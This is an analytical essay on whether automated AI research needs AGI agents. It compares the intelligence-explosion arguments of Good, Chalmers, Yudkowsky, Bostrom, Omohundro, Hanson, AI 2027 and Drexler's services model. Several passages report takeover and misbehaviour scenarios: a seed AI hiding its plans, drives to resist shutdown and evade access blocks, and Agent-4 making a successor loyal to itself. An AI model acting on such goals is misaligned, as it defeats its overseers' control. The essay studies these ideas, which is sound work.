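# Does an intelligence explosion through automated AI research require AGI agents?

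## What the question asks

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress happen in months or less. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind. Good added that people would need the machine to be docile enough to stay under control.

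Good wrote in his abstract that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines", so he was describing machines that design their successors rather than a program that edits itself. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes the process as a chain in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Ord calls this recursive self-improvement and uses the term very broadly, for both a system that improves its own files and a system that builds an entirely new one. He also includes cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains fizzle out.

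Other writers use a narrower definition. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system taking part in modifying itself, keeping the modifications, and using the revised version from then on. That is reasonable for a survey of self-improving software, but here it would settle part of the question by definition, because it assumes that the loop requires self-modification. The broader notion of recursive improvement leaves the question open. It is a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, wherever in the process the improvement happens.

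Recursive improvement can be weak. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, give the example of AI that curates or creates better training data for the next generation of models, and they think it plausible that this is already happening. That alone would not be an intelligence explosion. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three claims that people often treat as one: that AI assists research, that improvements in AI strengthen the assistance, and that the process becomes autonomous enough to sustain itself. Evidence for the first claim does not establish either of the others. An intelligence explosion requires a loop strong enough to make AI progress much faster, and whether that loop must also run without people is part of the dispute.

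### The chain of work behind a model

Where AI could enter the loop depends on how a company makes a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual stages. Developers collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data, then pre-train the model on it for weeks or months using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They post-train it using worked examples, human ratings, and problems whose answers a program can check. Finally, they connect the model to tools and filters, release it, and keep updating it.

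Automating AI research would mean automating the research and engineering tasks that each stage depends on. Preparing data, for example, involves deciding which documents to keep and building practice problems for post-training, and language models now do a good deal of both. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes companies using models at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions. One participant from a frontier company was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have built himself.

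Architecture is the arrangement of the network's parts. As early as 2017, researchers had programs that searched for better arrangements by trial and error, though people still had to define what the programs could search through. The training code includes the optimiser, which is the rule that adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) during training. Ord cites work from 2016 in which AI found better optimisers. Chip-level code sits below the training code and consists of short routines that tell the hardware how to carry out operations such as multiplying large grids of numbers. Small savings in these routines add up because a training run repeats them an enormous number of times. Ord's example is an AI system that found a more efficient multiplication method in 2022.

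The remaining tasks look more like science. Researchers write and launch experiments, watch large runs for signs of failure, and step in when something goes wrong. They design tests to evaluate the result, and score them. They also decide which ideas should get the limited supply of computing power, and skill at this is called research taste. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy institute in Washington, observes that models of AI research automation usually divide the required abilities into just two, software engineering and research taste.

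*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats automating these tasks as a matter of degree, ranging from a researcher using AI to suggest hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out every part of the work. In between, humans do less of the work and their role changes, for example from writing an experiment to checking that an AI system has designed and run it correctly.

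Automating one task speeds up the whole chain by less than it speeds up that task. Suppose that writing code takes half the time of a research project, and that AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project now takes 55 percent of its former time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because the other half of the work would remain. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that an experiment may still have to wait for scarce computing power, however quickly somebody wrote it.

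The natural unit for studying the loop is therefore the whole system of models, people, code and computers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop at that level and includes a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. In that model, the loop can be largely closed while people still play a substantial part, provided they can evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. This still leaves open what kind of AI does the work.

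### Services and agents

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the question its present form by contrasting two kinds of AI. The first, an AI service, performs a bounded task for a client, which may be a person or another program, with bounded time and resources. Drexler's usual example is machine translation, where the task ends once the system has translated the text. Being a service does not limit how much a system knows. A translation service could draw on more history, law and chemistry than any human being and still do nothing except translate.

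In Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general intelligence consists of a growing set of AI services, including services that develop new ones. He argues that this is enough for recursive improvement without an AGI agent.

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. An AGI agent, in the classic sense that Drexler criticizes, is a single system that is general, acts autonomously, modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world. The same system both develops new abilities and uses them.

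By 2026, "agent" has acquired a much weaker everyday meaning, which can easily confuse readers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a system, built on a language model, that pursues a goal by observing, acting and repeating until it reaches a stopping condition. A model that answers one question and stops is not an agent, but it becomes one when it runs in a loop with tools and memory. The ordinary program that supplies the loop, tools and memory is the scaffold (Chen and colleagues call it a harness).

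By this definition, any coding assistant that edits files, runs tests and tries again is an agent. AI companies' use of agents in their research therefore does not settle whether Drexler is right. His services explicitly include task-focused agents, but some of the systems these companies use are far more general than a translator. We can call these general research agents, meaning general-purpose models that carry out long research or coding tasks on their own but do not rewrite themselves.

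### Five properties in one phrase

The classic AGI agent combines five properties, and most of the confusion comes from treating evidence about one of them as evidence about all.

*Self-modification* means that a system changes its own code or weights and carries on as the changed version. *SIA* (2026) describes a small-scale case, a system that receives a task and an automatic checker and then improves both its scaffold and its model's weights without further human help. A model that writes training code for next year's model is not modifying itself, because its own weights stay the same, though it may contribute a great deal to its successor. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that, in automated research, improvement compounds "across systems, not within one". But Drexler grants that it may be natural to speak of self-modification if new code automatically replaces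 the old. He prefers a central development service that pools data from many copies of a system, builds an upgrade, and tests it before sending it out.

*Unity* means that one system carries out the whole development effort. A laboratory lacks it if one program filters data, another searches for faster chip-level code, a third grades the results and a human team decides what to try next. That laboratory can improve its AI, but no single system in it could do so alone. A thousand copies of the same model are harder to classify. They share their weights, but if each has its own assignment and memory, and people or ordinary software divide up the work, they resemble a workforce more than a single agent.

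A model that debugs training code and also drafts contracts has considerable *generality*, while a program that can only find faster ways to multiply matrices lacks it. Here again, it matters whether the term describes a single program or a collection of them. A large enough collection of narrow programs might cover every task in AI research even if none of the programs was general.

*Autonomy* means choosing one's own steps over a long task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI's role in the company's work has changed. Early chatbots produced short snippets that people copied into their editors, while current agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage on the paper's timeline, at an unknown future date, is agents capable enough to build and train models. A system can run unattended without being autonomous. For example, a search program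 that repeatedly proposes a change, tests it and keeps it if it helps can run for weeks with nobody watching, but a programmer fixed the order of its steps in advance.

Finally, *open-ended goals* are aims that reach beyond the assigned task. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut the cost of a training run by a tenth. The agent might choose and carry out a thousand steps on its own, succeed, and stop, which would take a lot of autonomy but only a bounded goal. An agent with open-ended goals would treat the assignment as a means to something further, and might gather extra computing power or resist shutdown because both would help later. Even without such an agent, the loop as a whole could have an open-ended direction, because companies have one. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to drive AI developers to automate their work as fast as they can, even where they dislike the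 side effects.

Real and imagined systems combine these properties in different ways:

| System | Self-modification | Unity | Generality | Autonomy | Open-ended goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that searches for faster chip-level code | No | No | No | No | No |
| Agent that rewrites its own scaffold to do better on one task | Yes | No | Depends on the model inside | Within the task | No |
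| General research agent | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not by design |
| Classic AGI agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The question of whether the loop needs AGI agents therefore divides into five: whether any system in the loop must rewrite itself, whether one system must contain the whole effort, whether the individual systems must be general, whether they must choose their own steps, and whether they must pursue aims beyond their assignments. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. For instance, a fast loop might require general and autonomous systems but not self-rewriting or open-ended goals. Drexler could then claim that he was right about AGI agents, and his critics could claim that they were right that narrow services would not be enough.

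### Necessary, quickest, or simply what gets built

The word "need" is also ambiguous. In the strict sense, a property is necessary if no loop can work without it. One clear counterexample refutes such a claim, but only if the loop is strong enough to produce an intelligence explosion. A loop of narrow tools that adds a few percent a year shows that recursive improvement does not require general systems, but it leaves open whether an intelligence explosion does.

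A claim about the quickest path is weaker and requires comparing paths. Drexler's main thesis is a claim of this kind. He argues that automating AI research is "the most direct path" to an intelligence explosion, because putting all the required abilities into one self-transforming agent would make the engineering harder. Someone could accept that an AGI agent is unnecessary and still think Drexler is wrong about speed, if coordinating separate research services takes more time than splitting up the work saves.

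Another question is what people will in fact build, which depends on money, rivalry and curiosity as much as on engineering. Drexler thinks somebody will probably create AGI unless others actively prevent it, even though he sees no compelling practical reason to create it. Toner and colleagues report that OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. That goal is evidence of what one company intends to build, but the company might choose a general, autonomous system either because the loop requires one or because it already sells one. A company can show that a property is unnecessary by getting a fast loop going without it, but using the property doesn't show that it is necessary.

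## Earlier models with an AGI agent at the centre

The best-known early accounts of an intelligence explosion centre on one very capable machine, but few of the writers claimed that this was the only way it could happen. Some assumed an AGI agent, and some thought it the most likely route. Two of the most cited arguments, by Good and the philosopher David Chalmers, do not require an AGI agent.

### Arguments that need only a good designer

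Good made his argument several times, and the earlier versions are clearer about who starts the loop. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined people educating a machine, teaching it how it is built, and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Here people want the better machine and use the existing machine's skill to design it.

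When Good discussed a machine's own motives, he treated them as an obstacle. He wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and in 1965 he recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it would lose its job. Both times he suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by acquiring new equipment. Self-modification enters his account only as a way around an uncooperative machine. He also expected machines to communicate so closely that whether there was one or several would be "a matter of definition". He still wanted a single machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations, to stop the machines from fighting each other.

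Good's remark about docility concerns what happens after the explosion begins. A machine that was not docile could still design a better one. Of the five properties, only generality is essential to Good's argument as he wrote it, because his definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers every intellectual activity.

In 2010 Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into explicit premises. He used "AI" for machines of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Each step holds unless something intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

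The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method that can be extended, as a computer program can, then somebody can extend it to build a more intelligent machine. The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. In the version that Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the one before, capability doubles every seven generations or so. But if each gain is only half the previous one (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations follow.

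Chalmers's premises depend heavily on returns and hardly on agency. They require some capacity that grows in step with the ability to create systems that have more of it. A research organisation made of many programs could have such a capacity, as long as it counts as a system. Chalmers discusses motives mainly as a possible obstacle to an explosion, since machines above the human level might not want to create successors.

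### Taking people out of the loop

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put an AGI agent at the centre of his scenario. The default scenario in his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is "a singular 'seed' AI, designed for self-improvement", which becomes superintelligent and quickly develops technologies such as nanotechnology. *Seed AI*, a page on LessWrong's community wiki, defines the term as an artificial general intelligence that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention. Such an AI might start with very little intelligence. Yudkowsky said he thought this scenario was the most likely one and the conservative assumption for anyone trying to make AI safe. Neither claim implies that an intelligence explosion requires an AGI agent.

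The main reason for having the system rewrite itself is speed. A seed AI finds an improvement to its own code, adopts it, and immediately uses the improved version to look for the next one. In 2013 Yudkowsky contrasted this with evolution and with human science. Natural selection produced *Homo erectus* but could not use *Homo erectus*-level intelligence to choose the next mutations. Humans have invented agriculture and computers but have not been able to use the gains to make their own brains larger or faster.

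Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate the importance of delay, though not as an argument by analogy. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next round, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released later, as the fission products broke down. With the same multiplication from immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Two feedback loops with the same return per cycle can therefore run at very different speeds. In AI research, the cycle would be longer if people had to read, discuss and approve each change, or if progress had to wait for new chip factories.

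This is a good argument for autonomy, but a weaker one for self-modification. A set of separate programs could also work without waiting for people, and a model that trains its successor can pass on its improvements, though it has to wait for the training run. Yudkowsky counted a system that writes "an entirely new AI" as self-improving, along with one that builds a better chip factory or earns money for server time. He also expected a careful project to reintroduce some delay. If developers require an AI to prove that each change preserves its goals, they may fall behind less restrained competitors.

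Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide audience, put the loop into a formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. The effort may come from the project's own staff, the rest of the world, or the system itself. Bostrom's crossover is the point beyond which most of the system's further improvement comes from its own work.

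Suppose, for illustration, that people contribute 100 units of effort a month, that the system contributes one unit for each point of its ability, and that raising its ability by one point takes 10 units. At an ability of 10, the total effort is 110 units and the system gains 11 points a month, nearly all of them from people's work. The crossover comes at an ability of 100, when the system contributes as much as people do and gains 20 points a month. At 1,000, it does about 91 percent of the work and gains 110 points a month. But if each point by then takes ten times as much effort, the gain is back to 11 points a month. Past the crossover, the system does most of the work, but progress speeds up only if recalcitrance rises more slowly than total effort.

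The formula doesn't require "the system" to be an agent, or even a single program. Bostrom also discussed other routes to superintelligence, including brain emulation and better-organised groups of people, and he recognised that a superintelligence could be made up of many lesser minds. The AGI agent appears in his account of how an AI might take over. In that scenario, a seed AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers and starts improving its own ability to design AI. It then hides its plans until it is strong enough to act on them.

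### A motive to improve

In Good's account, an AI improves itself because people ask it to. Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, argued that nobody would have to ask. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, identified several "drives", tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

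*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. A more efficient algorithm would help the robot in every later game rather than just one, so if it can predict this, it has a reason to improve itself. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. The robot also has a reason to get more computing power and to avoid being switched off, because it can't play chess when it is off. Omohundro doubted that barriers would help for long. He argued that if designers blocked a capable enough system from accessing its own code, it would treat the block as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second system to do the forbidden computation.

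Omohundro went further and argued that self-improving systems would all come to resemble one another. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever, using up resources and gaining nothing by its own standards. A system that can inspect itself would want to remove such inconsistencies. It would also want to write down its goals clearly and protect them, because a careless change to its goals could make every later version work against its current ones. It would end up close to the rational agent of economic theory. If he was right, it would matter less whether developers set out to build an AGI agent, because self-improvement would tend to produce one.

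Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking actions in the world, so his argument assumed agency from the start. His chess example also relies on a goal with no stopping point. Chess is a narrow subject, but more time and computing power always help a program that wants to win as many games as possible. A program that has to choose one move in one position has much less to gain from the future. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a reply on a research project's blog, objects that a program's goals have no meaning outside its search space. An ordinary chess program searches through sequences of chess moves, which don't include rewriting its own code.

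That objection is convincing for chess programs but less so for a system that can already edit files and run code, because changing software is among the actions it can consider. Omohundro's argument explains why some systems would want to improve themselves, but it does not show that the loop needs such a system, since a company that wants better AI can supply the motive. In 2013 Yudkowsky set motive aside for a similar reason. He agreed with Omohundro that most goals would favour greater capability, but thought researchers should first ask how fast an AI could improve if it were trying to.

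### Breadth, and where the explosion could start

The remaining reason for a single general system is that insights carry over from one field to another. Yudkowsky usually defined intelligence as efficient optimization across domains. He wrote that bees build hives and beavers build dams, whereas a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

His sketch of a fast explosion depends on this breadth. An AI first rewrites its software or gets hold of more servers. By the time those quick gains run out, it is clever enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make custom proteins, then uses the proteins to build molecular factories that make faster processors. A program that could only speed up code would have stopped after the first step.

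Breadth may help keep an explosion going without being needed to start one, though. Yudkowsky set a much lower requirement for starting one than Good had. He pointed out that an AI could be excellent at computer science and still poor at manipulating people. He even considered a specialised programming AI with less general intelligence than a mouse, which might improve itself significantly before getting stuck. His lower bound for the threshold was an optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into a faster form. Running a compiler on itself may make it faster, but it will not discover new kinds of optimization, so the gains soon stop. His upper bound was an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in many copies. He guessed that the threshold lay between the two, but said the guess came mostly from ignorance.

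### One project or the whole economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objected to the idea that a single project could pull so far ahead. He and Yudkowsky debated this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected as a book. Yudkowsky called his prediction "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him explaining that "fast" meant weeks or hours, and that the AI would end up far smarter than anything else around.

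Hanson observed that firms use tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle where each tool helps to improve the next and the last helps to improve the first. He imagined a company called UberTool, which asks investors to fund an especially promising circle of this kind. It plans to keep nearly all its improvements to itself until its tools are good enough to more or less take over the world. Hanson thought investors should be very sceptical, because bursts of mutual improvement usually run out, and a firm that shuts itself off gives up most of what the rest of the economy could sell it or teach it.

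This rests on a different view of intelligence. According to AI Impacts' interview summary, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. If he is right, progress should come from many small improvements in many places. He rejects the story, quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, in which a small team with a single AI system finds one big innovation in software architecture and races ahead of everyone.

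Yudkowsky replied that although knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the leading country has not left all the others behind because ideas cross borders, and countries that are behind can import them easily. Genes did not cross from early humans to chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees fell further and further behind. For AI, the outcome therefore depends on whether one project can use another's improvements. If AI designs differ too much to share code, or the leading projects keep their work secret, one project might pull far ahead of the others. If the designs are similar and the improvements are for sale, AI systems would advance together and no single system could take off alone.

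By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view. The success of open-source chess programs, whose developers could borrow each other's algorithms, helped persuade him that a distributed explosion was "not completely unthinkable". He still expected a local one, because with high enough returns even a seven-day lead could become decisive. But in his distributed scenario AI could also improve very quickly, without any one system containing the whole effort. He had already chosen the word "agency" rather than "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. He did not think a distributed explosion would be safe for people, because they could not install the new algorithms in their own brains and might be left out of the growth entirely.

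The table sets out how each author treated the AGI agent and which of the five properties his argument uses.

| Author | Place of the AGI agent | Properties the argument uses |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Not needed | Generality |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Assumed as the default and judged most likely | All five |
| Omohundro | Part of his definition of an intelligent system | Autonomy and open-ended goals, which lead to self-modification |
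| Chalmers | Not needed | None by name, only the ability to create more capable systems |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | One route, and the one he expected | Autonomy, and enough generality to do computer science |
| Bostrom | One route, but central to his takeover story | None in the formula, all five in the story |

Drexler later criticised such models for giving a single agent work that separate development services could do. This criticism applies much more to Yudkowsky's seed AI than to Good's or Chalmers's models.

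### Many copies in one company

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, keeps the general agents but mostly drops the program that rewrites itself. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Yet its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, because coding is just one part of the work and extra coders add less and less. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking at about fifty times human speed. Progress is then about fifty times as fast, and a shortage of computing power for experiments keeps it from going faster.

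The loop in *AI 2027* relies on generality and autonomy. The copies write code, design experiments and interpret results, and they work for long periods while the human staff struggle to keep up. Unity is harder to judge, because the copies share their weights and increasingly act as a group but are organised like the staff of a company. For most of the story, the model improves through OpenBrain's training process, which updates its weights every day from Agent-2 onwards. Self-modification in the classic sense appears only late in the darker of the two endings, when Agent-4 edits its own circuitry and becomes Agent-5.

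Open-ended goals play a different role in AI 2027 than in Omohundro's argument. Agent-4 accidentally acquires its own goals during training, so it plans to make its successor loyal to itself rather than to OpenBrain. These goals make the explosion dangerous, but research was speeding up long before Agent-4 developed them. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to models whose reasoning its staff can read, and still reaches superintelligence.

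In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a revised forecasting model. In it, coding is fully automated about three years later than in the group's earlier model, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

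## The argument that automated development services are enough

Yudkowsky and Omohundro asked what a given machine would do, whereas Drexler asks where AI systems come from. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler (2019) says they come from research and development, which he calls "a bunch of tasks to automate". He argues that automating those tasks leads to recursive improvement, which leads to comprehensive AI services.

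His report makes the case at length. Drexler assembled it from documents that he had shared online between December 2016 and November 2018, so pieces of the argument turn up in several different chapters. Put together, they run roughly like this:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every human task, a bit at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
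3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research, a bit at a time.
4. AI research consists of loosely coupled tasks, and none of them requires universal competence.
5. So a collection of separate, task-focused systems can do AI research without an AGI agent among them.
6. The better AI that comes out of this research improves the systems that do the research, which closes the loop.
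7. Packing the same abilities into one autonomous, self-modifying agent would be harder and would add nothing useful.
8. So automating research through separate services is the more direct path to an intelligence explosion.

Steps 1 to 3 closely follow a syllogism in the report's introduction, and the rest is a reconstruction.

Drexler presents step 1 as a hypothesis and doesn't try to prove it. He is mainly asking people who already expect superhuman AI to apply that expectation to AI research itself. In a 2018 talk, he recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing hyperparameters would require human judgment. (Hyperparameters are settings that researchers fix before training, such as the optimiser's step size.) Drexler replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind researchers then published a method that outperformed people at choosing hyperparameters.

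The first three steps do not favour services over agents. Someone who thinks only an AGI agent could automate AI research can accept all three. Drexler needs the claim about loosely coupled tasks to rule out that view.

### Separate tasks and universal competence

Drexler's examples of technical tasks are developing training algorithms and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), searching for architectures, and designing chips. Chip designers need to know what calculations the chips will run, but not how to write a good benchmark. Turning the technology into a product adds tasks such as consulting future users, building prototypes, monitoring the finished system, and serving customers.

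Drexler's model divides AI development into separate tasks, but he says those tasks could be spread across many organisations or concentrated in one. The model is therefore compatible with either side of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether one project could pull far ahead.

It is easy to accept that no task requires universal competence, because that is a very high bar, but this doesn't show that narrow systems are enough. In the 2018 talk, Drexler imagined training one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and asked what reward function could cover all of that. He thought it made more sense to see these as a collection of tasks. AI research clearly doesn't need a system that broad, or Good's ultraintelligent machine, but it might need one much broader than a chip designer or an architecture search. For example, choosing the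 next experiment might require one system to understand the data, the training code, the hardware and the recent literature together.

Drexler doesn't object to task-focused agents. He is inclined to call a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world, and is best thought of as directed toward goals, so a self-driving car counts. He claims in the report that general-purpose, self-transforming agents are possible "products—not components—of AI development systems". A development process could build an AGI agent without containing one, just as the process that builds a self-driving car doesn't have to drive.

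### What a self-improving agent would have to contain

Drexler thinks a single machine that improves itself only seems simpler than a laboratory full of tools that improve one another, because "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents". A self-improving agent would still have to find better algorithms, train new versions, test them and work out why some failed. The parts of the agent that did this would be equivalent to a fully automated AI research programme. The agent would also need tight integration and the ability to act on its own, which research tools can do without.

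Supporters of the classic model sometimes assume a future breakthrough in machine learning that makes self-improvement feasible. Drexler replies that he could assume the same breakthrough and apply it to the services. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats self-improvement as something an agent gets automatically. But Drexler also assumes, without saying so, that building many abilities into one system is harder than building them separately. If a single training process produced many abilities at once, the single system might be easier to build.

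He has a separate argument against self-modification, based on the difference between learning and competence. If a drug stopped an expert from forming new long-term memories, the expert could still solve hard problems, and we would still call that person intelligent. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence when they train a model, fix its weights and release it. The released model can do excellent work without learning anything more.

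The central development service that Drexler prefers to self-modification also has a large advantage in data. If a thousand cars drive similar roads and send it their recordings, it gathers experience a thousand times as fast as any single car and can spread the cost of training over the whole fleet. Drexler wrote that Tesla was then producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and that a car learning only from its own trips could not compete. Similarly, a company that runs thousands of copies of a research model gains more by training a successor on their pooled experience than by letting each copy edit itself. The advantage shrinks when the copies do very different work, because one copy's experience is then less useful to the others.

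### What developers would build first

Suppose that a laboratory is close to building a self-improving agent. By definition, such an agent can do the work of AI development. The laboratory will already have weaker versions, since developers build less capable systems first, using smaller datasets or less training, and the staff will know how to use them. Drexler argues that they would naturally use these systems for particular development tasks. Research would speed up before anyone had finished the agent. The tools might then make it possible to build a sealed, self-improving system, but the speed-up wouldn't depend on it.

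He thinks the opposite assumption has done harm, because people who believe that an intelligence explosion requires an autonomous, self-improving agent can see no such agent and conclude that there is nothing to prepare for.

An earlier version of the idea appears in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), a paper about safety. The paper describes an operation that takes three inputs: a base AI that does the work, an object AI that the base AI works on, and a measure of what counts as better.

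Improve(base AI, object AI, measure) → new AI

The base AI rewrites the object AI to produce a third system, and the base AI stays unchanged. A laboratory can use the same AI in both roles, so that it redesigns a copy of itself. The measure can be anything testable. Repeating the operation gives recursive improvement if the measure is "smarter", and if it is "smaller", a compact system that can still learn but has lost most of its knowledge of the world. The MDL in the title stands for minimum description length, a measure of this compactness. Drexler wanted to train such compact learners as narrow specialists and then combine them.

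Drexler's 2015 paper assumes that AI has already reached the threshold of rapid recursive improvement, so it doesn't explain how AI gets there. It also assumes that AI reaches this threshold before AI agents become dangerous. If agents become dangerous first, Drexler suggests that developers could go back to an early, harmless version and redevelop the ability in a controlled way. By 2019 he was arguing for this order instead of assuming it. He reasoned that an AI would need to be good at AI development before it could improve itself into something able to seize power, and that people could use that skill as soon as it appeared.

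This argument depends on gradual progress. If abilities improve in small steps, developers get many chances to use a moderately good research tool. If one training run went straight from a poor researcher to a highly capable agent, developers would have no useful tool in between. The argument also does not show that developers would build only tools. A company in a hurry could use its best systems for research and build an AGI agent as well.

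### General capability without a general system

The other attraction of an AGI agent is that it could take on any new task. In CAIS, the service of developing new services provides this ability instead. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In people, learning to program seems quite different from programming a machine, because learning happens in the person's own brain. The distinction matters much less for a computer system, which can provide a new capability by building another system that has it.

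A museum might want software to read its handwritten shipping records. One AI service collects the staff's requirements, and another proposes designs. Others prepare examples, train a model and test it against pages that people have already transcribed. The result is a new service that can read the records, although none of the systems that built it could do so, and none of them has changed. If the same collection of services could do this for any request, it would have general capability as a whole. Drexler says in his slides that the C in CAIS, which stands for "comprehensive", "does the work of" the G in AGI.

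Much of this follows from the definition. If general intelligence means the ability to develop whatever capability somebody asks for, then a collection of systems that can do so is generally intelligent, whatever it consists of. Whether a collection of specialised systems could do this is a question of fact. Drexler more or less grants this. He writes that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could offer services that CAIS could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps because they doubt that it is feasible. The definition removes the objection that general ability must belong to a single general machine, but it does not resolve the doubt about feasibility.

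In the same chapters, Drexler explains how the loop could continue indefinitely without open-ended goals. Designing a translation system with a given amount of computing power, in a reasonably short time, is a bounded task. So is designing a system that designs translation systems, or one that designs that system in turn. Each task ends when the result is delivered. Drexler adds that pressure for efficiency would keep components focused, since well-optimised ones "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". That holds if the developers penalise wasted computation and measure it well.

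### Following one improvement around the loop

Chip-level code is a good example because its effects are easy to trace. Drexler mentions tools that write such code in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay published between June 2025 and January 2026. The numbers here are only illustrative.

A company has a service that searches for faster chip-level routines. It uses a code-writing model to generate variants of one routine, runs each variant, checks that its outputs match the original's, and keeps the fastest correct one. The routine takes up 20 percent of training time, and the search finds a version that runs twice as fast. Training now takes 90 percent of its former time, so the same chips can do about 11 percent more training in a month.

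An engineer reviews the new routine and adds it to the training code. The company then trains its next code-writing model and completes 11 percent more training in the usual number of days. A testing service finds that the new model solves more programming problems than the old one, so the company uses it in its code-writing service. The routine-search service sends its next request to the new model, gets better suggestions, and finds a time saving that the old model had missed in a different routine.

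That completes the loop, and no system in it has modified itself. The search service changed the training code, which is a separate program. The training code produced a new set of weights without changing the old model's weights. The testing service changed nothing. One could say that the company as a whole improved itself, but only by choosing to treat it as a single system.

The example also works without unity or open-ended goals. It needs little autonomy, because people could fix the order of the steps in advance. It is much less informative about whether generality is needed. The search and testing services are narrow, but the code-writing model might well be a general-purpose language model. A program trained only on chip-level code could replace it if it wrote equally good code.

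One round of improvement doesn't make an intelligence explosion, either. If the company doubled the speed of the same routine again, it would save only another 5 percent of the original training time. Progress would speed up only if better models kept finding enough new savings, in routines or elsewhere, to replace those already used up.

### Five assumptions

Drexler's argument needs at least five assumptions, and he defends some of them better than others.

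Drexler assumes that developers can separate the tasks. He cites the AI research community, where loosely connected groups improve different parts of the technology and no central system does everything. But some decisions affect several tasks at once. A new architecture may need different data, different optimiser settings and new chip-level code. Drexler addressed this problem in 2015, when he described engineering teams whose specialists pass requirements and possible solutions back and forth until the parts fit. Developers can therefore separate tasks that depend on one another, as long as this exchange takes little effort compared with the work itself.

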